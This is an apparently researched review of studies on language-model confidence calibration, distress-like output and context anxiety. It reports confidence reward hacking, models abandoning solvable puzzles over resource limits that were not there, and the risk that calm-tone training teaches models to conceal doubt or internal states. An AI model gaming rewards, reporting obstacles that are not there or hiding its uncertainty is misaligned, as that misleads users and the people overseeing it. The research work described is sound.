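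> Question: In what year did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open? Answer: 1932. How confident are you that the answer is correct, from 0 to 100 per cent?

Six open models answered multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, they were 18 percentage points more confident in their own answers when they stated confidence as a percentage, and 27 points more confident when they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The paper's summary describes the effect as up to 26 per cent, but that is close to the six-model average for phrases, and individual models ranged from 2.5 points (Llama 3.1 70B) to 46 (Qwen3 30B) on that scale. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in its own answers, by 11 points with percentages and 22 with phrases.

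This is the opposite of what would be expected from a sycophantic model, which would rate the user's answer more highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having produced an answer as evidence that the answer is good.

Presenting the answer as the user's lowered ECE by an average of 18 points for percentages and 26 for phrases. But the test favours any method that lowers confidence, because the researchers attributed each of the four options to the model in turn, and three of every four were wrong. They did find similar, mostly smaller differences in confidence on mathematics problems and other questions without listed options.

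The correction also leaves considerable overconfidence. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should total 100 per cent. Depending on how the researchers asked, the totals were about 198 to 315 per cent for the model's own answers and 135 to 243 per cent for the user's. The researchers measured ECE, Brier scores and average confidence but not AUROC, so it is unclear whether the new framing helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

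Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues traced most of the original problem to instruction tuning. When they measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the options, ECE was on average 13 points higher in tuned models than in base models, and the chat format added about 3 more. Han and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered self-reported neuroticism. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model describe itself as calmer while making its confidence less accurate. This is reason to doubt any simple link between good calibration and low neuroticism, though the inference combines two studies and relies on a questionnaire.

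### Agreement between repeated answers

A researcher can also estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and the researcher counts how many answers match. If seven out of ten answers are "1932", the confidence in that answer is 70 per cent.

Using agreement between repeated answers to measure confidence fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared answers to trivia questions with three further answers from the same model. All three agreed with the original mistake in four of nine DeepSeek errors and two of eight Claude Sonnet errors. The AUROC for agreement was 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, compared with 0.920 and 0.959 for stated confidence. These figures are rough because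 there were so few errors. Three samples also allow only four levels of agreement, so many answers get the same score.

In that study, rewording the confidence prompt without changing its meaning moved the stated confidence of between 4.0 and 9.1 per cent of answers across a threshold of 80 per cent. A user who checked every answer below the threshold would therefore check different answers depending on the wording.

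*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and found that agreement did relatively better on harder questions. Agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence, but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. Neither measure was reliable on its own, and all the differences between them were within the margin of uncertainty.

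Generating ten answers also takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. A model trained to state in a single answer how often its repeated answers usually agree would need less. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B, but the preregistered version failed. Nearly all the training examples carried high confidence, so the model's best strategy was to write 95 per cent for every question.

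Before that training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. A small classifier using the model's internal activations reached 0.805. The activations evidently contained information about the answer's correctness that the stated confidence didn't reflect.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) doesn't use stated confidence, partly because it can vary between answers that mean the same thing. The method rewards a model when its right answers agree and when its wrong answers disagree. If this works, agreement becomes a better guide to accuracy, but the user still isn't shown a confidence level.

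### Why a scoring rule rewards honest probabilities

Training can change the confidence a model states. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, the model loses nothing by guessing wildly, and its stated confidence has no effect on the score.

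A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. The Brier score supplies one:

reward = 1 − (p − c)²

Suppose an answer has a true probability q of being right. The model earns 1 − (p − 1)² if it is right and 1 − p² if it is wrong, so the expected reward is

q × [1 − (p − 1)²] + (1 − q) × [1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The stated confidence p appears only in the last term, which is zero when p equals q and lowers the average score otherwise. If q is 0.7, the average score is 0.79 for stating 70 per cent, 0.75 for 90 per cent and 0.70 for 100 per cent.

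Some reasonable-looking formulas don't have this property, such as 1 − |p − c|, which uses the plain distance. When q is 0.7, a model that honestly states 70 per cent earns 0.58 on average, but it would earn 0.70 by stating 100 per cent, so training would push it towards claiming certainty. Squaring the distance penalises confident mistakes enough to prevent this.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same kind of rule by averaging the reward over users with different tolerances for risk. When every level of tolerance is equally common, the result is a correctness reward plus a Brier penalty.

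With the Brier reward alone, a model could write nonsense, state 0 per cent confidence and receive the full reward of 1, because the term q(1 − q) is zero when an answer is certain to be wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can arise with practical datasets.

Adding one point for a right answer removes the incentive to give deliberate nonsense. The expected total for an honest model is then 1 + q², which rises with accuracy. An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right earns 1.49 on average, while deliberate nonsense still earns 1. But giving calibration too much weight can bring the incentive back. If calibration counted three times as much as correctness, an honest answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right would earn 2.67 on average, and nonsense would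 earn 3.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a method that combines the two rewards. For a certain class of proper scoring rules, a proof shows that the RLCR reward encourages a model to give its most probable answer with a calibrated confidence. The proof covers only the reward, so experiments are still needed to show how close training brings a model to this behaviour.

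### Training confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, start from the observation that a reasoning model has different information before and after it works on a problem. Beforehand, it can estimate only whether it is likely to solve problems like this one. Afterwards, it can judge a particular answer. CALIBER trains both estimates:

1. The model reads the problem and states its chance of solving it.
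2. It reasons and gives an answer.
3. It states the chance that this answer is right.
4. The training program compares the initial estimate with the share of several attempts that succeeded, and the final estimate with the result of this attempt.

If six out of eight attempts succeed, the target for the initial estimate is 75 per cent in all eight. The target for the final estimate is 100 per cent in the six successful attempts and 0 per cent in the other two. The total reward is the sum of a Brier reward for each estimate, one point for a right answer and one point for following the format.

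Finlay and colleagues had to train the initial estimate on its own first, for 400 of the 500 steps with their 7-billion-parameter model. When they trained everything together from the start, the initial estimates collapsed to a few values.

The training data were 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter model's final estimate on other problems from the same collection. CoCA-lite is a simplified version of an earlier method in which the model states its confidence only before the reasoning.

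| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.137 | 0.609 | 75.1% |
| Correctness reward only | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| RLCR | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| CoCA-lite | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

Rewarding correctness alone made the model more accurate but its stated confidence less well calibrated. RLCR reversed most of the calibration loss, and CALIBER reduced expected calibration error (ECE) only slightly further at this size. The gap between the two methods was larger for the 7-billion-parameter model, where ECE was 0.092 with RLCR and 0.028 with CALIBER. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, CALIBER lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in the larger model and 0.9 points in the smaller one.

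CoCA-lite is a real case of the problem in the worked example. Its ECE is almost as low as CALIBER's, but its AUROC is close to 0.5, which suggests that its stated confidence was nearly the same for every problem.

The mathematics scores are probably a little too high. Finlay and colleagues saved each model at several points in training, then used the same 1,000 problems to choose the best version and to report its results. They also discarded malformed and repetitive responses before calculating the scores. They treated every method this way, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the exact figures.

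*RL-ARC* (2026) follows a related idea and trains with the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Whether calibration carries over to new tasks

A user's questions will rarely resemble the training problems. Finlay and colleagues tested their models without further training on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (general trivia) and SimpleQA. These are the ECE figures for the 30-billion-parameter model:

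| Training | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| RLCR | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| CALIBER | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

Calibration learned from mathematics clearly helped on science and trivia, but the model remained poorly calibrated on SimpleQA. It got about 5 per cent of those questions right, and even after CALIBER, its confidence was off by an average of 40 points. This is another example of the hard-easy effect.

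Finlay and colleagues also trained versions with the targets for the initial and final estimates swapped. The smaller model did slightly better with the swap on the familiar mathematics problems, but both models had a higher ECE on all three new tasks. Matching each estimate to the information available at the time seems to matter most when the questions are unfamiliar.

Other methods also transfer partially to new tasks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tuned models for calibration, then averaged their stated confidence over repeated answers that agreed. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 17.62 to 9.67 points on familiar tasks and from 30.53 to 18.19 on new ones. The trained models were therefore about as badly calibrated on new tasks as the original models had been on familiar ones.

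*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a companion model to supply the confidence. The companion still worked with later versions of the main model and with some models trained by other methods, but the benefit became less consistent as those models diverged from the original. For agents that carry out longer tasks, *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that calibration transferred best between tasks that require similar thinking. A calibrator trained on seven varied datasets gave the best results on an eighth it hadn't seen.

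*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence estimates based on a model's internal activations didn't transfer reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. The method doesn't use stated confidence, so this result isn't direct evidence against CALIBER, but it suggests that models may lack a single internal signal of confidence that works for every subject.

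Nearly all these tests used questions whose answers a program or judge could grade, so they provide little evidence about the emotional conversations where neuroticism-like output is more likely.

### Whether the number matches the prose

The second proposal requires the wording of a reply to be calibrated. Asking for confidence in a separate prompt, as AFCE does, doesn't change the answer, and neither does counting repeated answers. CALIBER could change the wording indirectly. Its calibration rewards depend only on the stated figures, but Finlay and colleagues applied the total reward to the whole response, so training could also alter the language of the reasoning, though they didn't measure this.

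The confidence a model states in percentages and in words doesn't always change by the same amount. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attributed an answer to Llama 3.1 8B instead of the user, the model's confidence rose by 8 points on the percentage scale and 24 points on the scale of phrases. The questions and answers were the same, so the phrases can't simply be the percentages put into words. However, the model chose its phrases from a list, which is different from writing a doubtful sentence.

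*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews several studies of how models express doubt. One found that models hedge little because they favour sounding helpful and decisive, and another found that they use hedging words inconsistently. In a third, models that explained their reasoning step by step stated about 94 per cent confidence on average, however good the explanation was. A fourth found that models were less likely to explain probabilities to users who wrote in anxious language. This matters for the second proposal because a model might give careful probabilities in a quiz but omit them in the conversations where a calm, accurate reply would help most.

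Researchers have to turn hedges into probabilities before they can compare them with the percentages a model states. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of how much confidence hedging expressions convey, then built a small program that converts hedges into scores. A researcher could score a model's ordinary replies with such a program, ask the model separately for a percentage, and check whether the two differ widely.

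A converter would also let researchers use data that other studies discard. Michael and colleagues left out 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their preregistered plan had no way to score them.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) works in the other direction, matching ranges of confidence to hedging phrases. The matches draw on earlier research into how people interpret 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite". Training then teaches the model to put a suitable phrase within its answer or at the end. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* reports that this kind of fine-tuning makes hedges better calibrated. Of the corrections described here, this one most directly changes what the user reads, so it is the best candidate for testing the second proposal, although it targets hedges rather than apologies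 or other signs of distress.

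## Whether calibrated confidence reduces neuroticism-like output

Calibration could make a model sound calmer if it produces worried or apologetic text because its confidence in its answers is too low. But models are more often overconfident, and the distress-like text researchers have recorded mostly follows repeated rejection by a user. The treatment that reduced this text most trained a model to prefer calmer replies, without adjusting its stated confidence.

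### The argument behind the proposal

The argument has four premises:

1. Calibration makes a model express less doubt.
2. The wording of its replies changes along with its stated confidence.
3. Misjudged confidence causes its worry and self-criticism.
4. Whoever scores the replies can tell doubt from distress.

Calibration can raise a model's stated confidence as well as lower it. Suppose a model states 90 per cent confidence on hard questions but gets only 70 per cent right, while on easy questions it states 75 per cent and gets 95 per cent right. Calibration would lower its confidence on the hard questions and raise it on the easy ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, its average confidence would stay at 82.5 per cent. The hard-easy effect makes this mix of overconfidence and underconfidence likely, so whether calibration adds or removes doubt overall depends on what users ask.

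Stating uncertainty as a number could still make a model sound calmer than an anxiously worded guess would, but a developer could train the model to do this whether or not the number was accurate.

The second premise fails for any method that corrects the confidence score after the model has written its reply. The third is harder to judge. If a model writes "I'm terrified this is wrong" about an answer with a 95 per cent chance of being right, it is underconfident, and calibration might remove the worry. But calibration might not remove self-criticism such as "I'm hopeless, I've failed you again" after a real mistake, because the model's confidence in that answer could already have been correctly close to zero.

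### Models that act anxious or careless

*Judging with Personality and Confidence* tested how trait prompts change a model's confidence. Models rated how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a complete answer). The researchers then showed each model its rating and asked how confident it was in it, from 0 to 100. Human assessors had already labelled the passages, so the researchers could check whether each rating was right.

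The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Each ran under 11 conditions, one with no trait prompt and ten with a prompt for a high or low level of one Big Five trait. The about 15,500 passages came from three test collections.

GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3 also did the task with a second prompt, which the researchers call chain-of-thought. Its instructions were to split the problem into steps but output only the final rating. The models therefore wrote no steps, so comparing the two prompts provides little evidence about step-by-step reasoning. Counting both prompts, the researchers could compare each trait condition with the default in 24 combinations of model, prompt and collection.

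They used three measures of confidence, which simplify to:

RO = 1 − average confidence in wrong answers

RU = average confidence in right answers

HMR = 2 × RO × RU ÷ (RO + RU)

RO measures how well a model avoids overconfidence, and RU measures how well it avoids underconfidence. HMR, the harmonic mean of rewards, is high only if both are reasonably high. In the study's example, a model gives three right answers with confidence of 90, 60 and 40 per cent, and two wrong answers with confidence of 85 and 30 per cent. RU is the average confidence in the right answers, 0.633. RO is 1 minus the average confidence in the wrong answers, 0.575, which gives 0.425. HMR is therefore 0.51.

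The table shows some results from the 2019 collection, without the second prompt. It lists RO converted back into average confidence in wrong answers, where lower is better.

| Trait prompt | GPT-4o: wrong answers | GPT-4o: right answers | GPT-4o: HMR | Llama 3 8B: wrong answers | Llama 3 8B: right answers | Llama 3 8B: HMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 96% | 0.20 | 58% | 52% | 0.46 |
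| High neuroticism | 80% | 92% | 0.33 | 30% | 29% | 0.41 |
| Low neuroticism | 92% | 97% | 0.14 | 62% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Low conscientiousness | 84% | 94% | 0.28 | 44% | 50% | 0.53 |

The high-neuroticism prompt reduced overconfidence in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where the results were mixed. It usually lowered confidence in right answers too. High conscientiousness tended to raise both. On the same collection, it raised Llama 3 70B's confidence in right answers from 92 to 95 per cent and in wrong answers from 80 to 85 per cent.

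The low-conscientiousness prompt gave the most consistent improvement, with a better RO and HMR than the default in all 24 comparisons. But with GPT-4o, the high-neuroticism prompt had a higher HMR on all three collections.

But HMR is a poor measure of calibration. If a model states the same confidence c every time, its HMR is 2c(1 − c), which is 0.18 at 90 per cent and 0.50 at 50 per cent. A model that is right nine times out of ten would therefore score better by stating 50 per cent confidence than by stating the accurate 90. Four of the five models started with very high confidence, so almost any prompt that lowered their confidence would have raised their HMR.

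The gap between confidence in right and wrong answers is a better measure of whether the added doubt was useful. GPT-4o's gap widened from 7 to 12 points with the high-neuroticism prompt, which means its confidence fell more on wrong answers than on right ones. Llama 3 8B was already more confident when wrong than when right, and the same prompt lowered both figures by more than 20 points. The worst case was GPT-4o-mini on another collection, where confidence dropped from 87 to 38 per cent in right answers but only from 76 to 56 per cent in wrong ones.

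Trait prompts also changed the ratings themselves, so the sets of right and wrong answers differ between conditions. Prompting for low agreeableness most consistently brought the ratings closest to the human labels. The researchers suggest that training makes assistants rate too generously, and that a more critical persona offsets this.

They then had a small classifier use the ratings and confidence figures from all 11 conditions to predict the human labels on a fourth collection. With GPT-4o-mini and the plain prompt, the classifier's agreement with the labels (kappa) was 0.364, compared with 0.321 without the confidence figures and 0.311 for the best single condition. The personas' different levels of confidence evidently carried some information about the passages.

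### What the personas mean for calibration

These results raise a problem for the second proposal. On all three collections, the low-neuroticism prompt made GPT-4o more confident in its wrong answers, while the high-neuroticism prompt made it less confident in them. Calibrating an overconfident model would move its stated confidence towards the anxious persona's and away from the calm persona's.

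The prompts exaggerate this link because they contain direct instructions to express confidence or doubt. The low-neuroticism prompt includes the instruction to "convey confidence and emotional stability", and the high-neuroticism one includes "mention your fears or doubts". A model that follows either instruction will change its confidence figures whether or not calmness and confidence are otherwise connected.

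The low-conscientiousness prompt is more encouraging. It doesn't mention confidence or worry and specifies a "relaxed and unhurried" tone, yet it reduced overconfidence every time. A model can evidently state more modest confidence without acting worried, which is what the proposal needs. But the prompt also includes instructions to act disorganised and forgetful. The careful persona was the more overconfident one, which matters for combining both proposals.

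The study changed the models' persona and measured their confidence, whereas the proposal would change their confidence and look for an effect on the text. An effect in the first direction doesn't imply one in the second. Calibration training also doesn't give a model a character to imitate. And because the models in this study output only numbers, there was no text in which distress could have appeared or been reduced.

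### Confidence in anxious people

Studies of people have found a similar pattern. In *Differential pathways from personality to risk-taking*, He and Lei (2025) gave 110 university students the BFI-2, a general knowledge test that measured overconfidence, and a gambling task with known odds. Students with higher negative emotionality, the BFI-2's name for neuroticism, took fewer risks. Their lower overconfidence accounted statistically for about 73 per cent of that association. The standardised indirect effect was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.364 to −0.091).

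He and Lei measured the students' traits and overconfidence but didn't change either, so the result can't show that anxiety reduces overconfidence, let alone that reducing overconfidence affects anxiety. They also cite recent evidence that overconfidence may not be a stable difference between people. Han and colleagues used human research to predict the opposite relationship, that higher neuroticism goes with more overconfidence. The human evidence is too mixed to support a firm expectation about models.

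*Judging with Personality and Confidence* cites another finding, that people high in neuroticism often underestimate their own performance. Better calibration would make such people more confident, so the second proposal sounds reasonable for them. Some of its appeal may come from this picture of an anxious, underconfident person, which doesn't fit an overconfident model well.

### What sets off distress-like text

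Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, studied when models write as if distressed. They tested nine models from seven families on number puzzles with no solution, simple questions such as the capital of France, and prompts from real users. The user rejected whatever the model answered, two to seven times in a row. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, found the most negative quote in each reply and rated it from 0 to 10.

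The rating instructions separated distress from effort fairly well. Repeated attempts at a puzzle didn't count as distress, and a quote had to explicitly express frustration, anger or distress. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescored 260 replies and came within one point of the first judge's score on 78 per cent of them.

Google's Gemma and Gemini models showed the most frustration. In the eight-turn conversations, Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more, which the study counts as high frustration, more than 70 per cent of the time. Models outside these two families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Gemma's replies included "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem" and, at the top of the scale, incoherent text full of crying emojis. Newer models may behave differently, but the comparison shows that such distress isn't a general feature of language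 models.

Soligo and colleagues then changed what the model saw during the puzzles to find out what was driving the distress.

| What the model saw | Average frustration | Replies scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections and its own earlier answers | Rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns | About 80% by turn 5 |
| "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejections | Stayed near 1.7 | Almost none |
| Rejections, with its earlier answers hidden | Rose from 1.7 to 3.4 | About 14% by turn 5 |
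| The whole conversation in one message | Reached 5.7 by turn 8 | 77% by turn 8 |

Rejection by the user was the main cause of the model's distress, and seeing its own earlier replies made the distress much worse. Being stuck on an impossible puzzle wasn't enough to cause it. If the model misjudged its chances of solving the puzzle, it presumably also did so when the user only said "Continue", since the puzzle was just as impossible then. Soligo and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but misjudged confidence alone doesn't seem to explain the distress.

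Calibrated confidence might still help reduce neuroticism-like output. One of the real user prompts asked about a "De Monsa rule", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 said they couldn't identify. After several rejections, Claude replied that it had no information about the rule and wouldn't invent any. Gemma 3 12B's reply expressed distress, calling its own performance "simply unacceptable", and then made the unfounded claim that the rule was part of United States copyright law. A model calibrated enough to reply that it didn't know the rule would have had less to apologise for.

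This is probably the best case for the second proposal, though it is a single example. A well-calibrated model would need to keep saying "I don't know" when it doesn't, and stick to a correct answer when a user wrongly rejects it. Calibration tests usually present each question once, so a model could do well on them and still stop doing this after a user's third rejection. Firmness can also count against a reply on this scale. The judge gave Claude's reply 4 out of 10, perhaps because it told the user that further objections wouldn't change the answer.

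The effect of instruction tuning on distress gives another reason for doubt. Soligo and colleagues had base and instruction-tuned models continue the same partly written replies. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed broadly similar levels of frustration, but instruction tuning raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning made confidence less accurate on average across six open models. If poor calibration were the main cause of distress, tuning should have raised distress in all three families. However, the two studies didn't test the same set of models.

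### Worry about running out of tokens

No study appears to have measured both a model's confidence in its answers and its emotional expression. The nearest, *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), concerns a different kind of estimate, whether a task will fit within the model's token limit. It examines what developers call context anxiety, in which a model acts worried that a task won't fit when it will.

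The researchers gave six reasoning models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. A puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks take 4,095. A panel of language models checked the reasoning for statements such as "exceeds my capacity". Afterwards, each reasoning model estimated how many tokens its solution had needed, and the researchers divided the estimate by the true number.

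Models overestimated the tokens a task needed by about 24 per cent when they expressed context anxiety, and underestimated them by 19 per cent when they didn't. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that miscalibration contributes to the anxiety, but the errors were similar in size in both groups and differed in direction. Correcting the estimates might reduce anxiety when a model predicts that it will run out of room, but it would also raise estimates that were too low.

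After allowing for the model and the number of disks, responses with context anxiety were 15 percentage points less likely to be correct. The correct ones were about 54 per cent longer than correct responses without it. Responses that abandoned the task, citing a lack of resources, accounted for 73 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 11 per cent of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

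The study can't establish that bad estimates cause the worry, because the models gave their estimates after finishing. A model that has just written that a puzzle is too long may give a high estimate to match. "This exceeds my capacity" is also a claim about resources and doesn't necessarily express distress, though it fits the "unreasonable worry" in the definition of anxiety because all the puzzles were within the models' limits.

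### Calming a model without calibrating it

Soligo and colleagues first tried reassuring Gemma by telling it at the start of the conversation that it was "naturally calm and centered when working through problems" and adding encouragement to each rejection. In three-turn conversations, this lowered average frustration from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 per cent of replies still scored 5 or more. That rate was higher than for any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families without reassurance. The opening message is also close to a trait prompt for low neuroticism, which was associated with more overconfidence in GPT-4o.

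Only one kind of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), worked much better. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. Soligo and colleagues used 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply to the same impossible puzzle. Across their evaluations, the share of Gemma's replies scoring 5 or more for frustration fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent. The training used only number puzzles, but frustration also fell on factual questions and real user prompts. Scores on mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional intelligence tests didn't drop.

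Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies didn't reduce the distress it expressed. One version of the training, which used replies from an enthusiastic teacher persona, slightly increased it. In puzzle conversations with hostile or disappointed users, the model trained on those replies averaged 1,074 words per reply, compared with 447 for the original model. Soligo and colleagues suspect the extra prose left more room for emotional expression.

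DPO was better at preventing distress than at ending it. When the researchers had the trained model continue a reply that already expressed extreme frustration, 38 per cent of its continuations still scored 5 or more. If a chatbot reached such a state, the user might need to start a new conversation.

Igbinedion and colleagues also trained on selected examples, teaching GPT-OSS-20B to imitate reasoning that had solved the Tower of Hanoi without any context anxiety. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks. The rate of detected worry fell from 0.28 to 0.12 on puzzles with five disks and from 0.63 to 0.34 on puzzles with seven. Accuracy rose from 76.7 to 83.3 per cent with five disks. With 30 puzzles for each number of disks, that is a gain of two puzzles.

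A comparison model trained on all correct solutions, including anxious ones, solved only 46.7 per cent of the five-disk puzzles. Choosing calm examples therefore seems to have helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few puzzles. The main results include rates of worry and accuracy after training but no new token estimates, so they don't show whether the calmer model had become better calibrated.

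Both studies reduced worry or distress by selecting calmer text, and neither corrected a confidence figure. A developer who wants less neuroticism-like output therefore has a more direct method than calibration, with measured results, though this doesn't prove calibration would fail.

### When calm hides warranted doubt

Reducing neuroticism-like output can also remove doubt that the user needs. This risk is greatest when the scoring counts doubt as a sign of neuroticism, as in the coding-agent study, where hedging was part of the cautious, fairly neurotic profile.

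Soligo and colleagues did not count hedging as a sign of emotion in their main frustration scale, but they did in a separate test, where one model tried to provoke emotions and another scored the transcripts. The scoring guide for fear lists "cautious language, hedging, seeking reassurance" among its markers. It gives confident, calm replies the lowest score and gentle expressions of uncertainty a slightly higher one. If calibration made an overconfident model hedge more, the model's fear score could rise even though its answers had improved.

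The DPO examples show how training can remove doubt. In one pair, the puzzle is to turn $16 into $57 by adding $11, adding $15 and doubling, each exactly once. No order works. The frustrated reply shouts "I give up", says there may be something wrong with the question and answers that there is no solution, which is correct. The calm reply, which training made more likely, thanks the user and starts trying the possibilities again. Training on that pair rewards composure but also discourages a correct conclusion.

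One pair doesn't show that the trained model lost its ability to recognise impossible puzzles, and its scores on other tests held up. But those tests measured accuracy, and a model can stay accurate while becoming less likely to admit doubt. In the most frustrated reply quoted from its puzzle conversations, the trained model cheerfully writes "You are relentless, and I appreciate that!" and proposes yet another approach to an unsolvable puzzle.

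The labels in the training data were also imperfect. Another calm reply, scored 0 for negative emotion, includes the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". A developer who relies on such scores could train out some useful doubt and still leave some distress.

Soligo and colleagues also considered whether training might hide emotions without removing whatever produced them. Their results in Gemma suggest that training changed more than the model's output. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them, while training only from layer 40 onwards did not. Measurements in the middle layers also showed weaker signs of negative emotion. The researchers warn that a more capable model might learn to conceal such states.

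Doubt could be hidden in the same way. Gemma 3 4B's activations already predicted its mistakes much better than its stated confidence did. Training that rewards a calm tone might widen that gap by teaching a model to leave out doubts that its activations still reflect.

A researcher could check for this by asking the same questions before and after treatment and looking only at the wrong answers. The treatment has worked if distress falls while the model's replies express as much doubt about those answers as before. If average confidence in wrong answers rises, as it did when GPT-4o played the calm persona, the model has become more soothing but less trustworthy.

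## How longer reasoning changes confidence

A developer who wants a careful, calm model might both prompt it to reason step by step and calibrate its stated confidence. Longer reasoning can disrupt that calibration because it changes the model's accuracy and its stated confidence, though not always by the same amount.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions directly, gets 60 right and states 70 per cent confidence on average. With longer reasoning, it gets 65 right but states 85 per cent confidence. Its accuracy has improved, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy has grown from 10 points to 20. A user who trusted the stated confidence would expect 15 wrong answers and get 35.

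Some studies have found this pattern and others the reverse. The result depends largely on whether the extra reasoning covers other answers or only supports the first one.

### How an early guess gathers support

Models often settle on a likely answer in their first few sentences, and what they write next tends to fit it. If a model first guesses that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930, it might add that construction began in the 1920s and that large bridges take years to build. Both statements are true, but they make 1930 look better supported even though they fit 1932, the correct year, equally well.

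Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, built a simple mathematical model of this idea. The language model picks an answer at the start, every later step depends on that choice, and confidence rises with the share of steps that support it. If the choice never changes, accuracy stays the same however long the reasoning gets. Any rise in confidence then worsens calibration, or improves it if the model started out underconfident. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models sometimes change their answers partway through.

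The best evidence for early commitment comes from models that answer questions about images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured the probability that models internally assigned to their answers. Step-by-step prompting tended to raise this probability whether the answer was right or wrong, so the probability became a worse guide to which answers to trust. Longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence, so length alone didn't explain the rise.

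To test whether mentions of the answer were responsible, the researchers blanked out the chosen answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning of 3,900 responses, then recalculated the probability of the same final answer. The scores below are prediction rejection ratios, where 0 means confidence is no better than chance at picking out wrong answers and 1 means it is perfect.

| Reasoning before the answer | Prediction rejection ratio |
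|---|---|
| None | 0.498 |
| Step by step | 0.141 |
| Step by step, with the answer blanked out | 0.475 |
| Step by step, with random words blanked out | 0.210 |

Blanking out the answer reversed most of the loss caused by reasoning, so when a model has already written its answer several times, that repetition is part of why it gives the answer a high probability.

Stated confidence may be less vulnerable to inflation from longer reasoning. Welch and colleagues also asked the models whether their answers were correct and measured the probability of "yes", which didn't rise systematically with reasoning. On visual mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting made this measure better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the measure separated them less well in a related model trained to reason.

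Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how models reason when they already favour an answer. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and measured initial belief by the probabilities from direct answers. In their main analysis, of Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, the model wrote shorter reasoning when its initial belief was strong, with more explanation of the favoured answer and fewer reasons against the alternatives. It was also more likely to keep its initial answer.

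Some of that is sensible, since a strong belief is often right and an easy question needs less argument. But when the model starts out confidently wrong, reasoning is less likely to correct the mistake.

*DERELAB* (2026) tested a similar tendency by giving models new evidence that conflicted with their earlier conclusions. It found statistically significant confirmation bias (favouring what one already believes) in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. But the benchmark scored more than 9,000 turns per model, so even a negligible bias could reach significance, and in one case it did.

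### What larger reasoning budgets do

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports with scientists' confidence in them, from low to very high. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, hid the labels on 300 statements and asked models to guess them. The task measures how well a model predicts experts' confidence in a claim. It is only indirect evidence about how well the model can judge the chance that its own answer is right.

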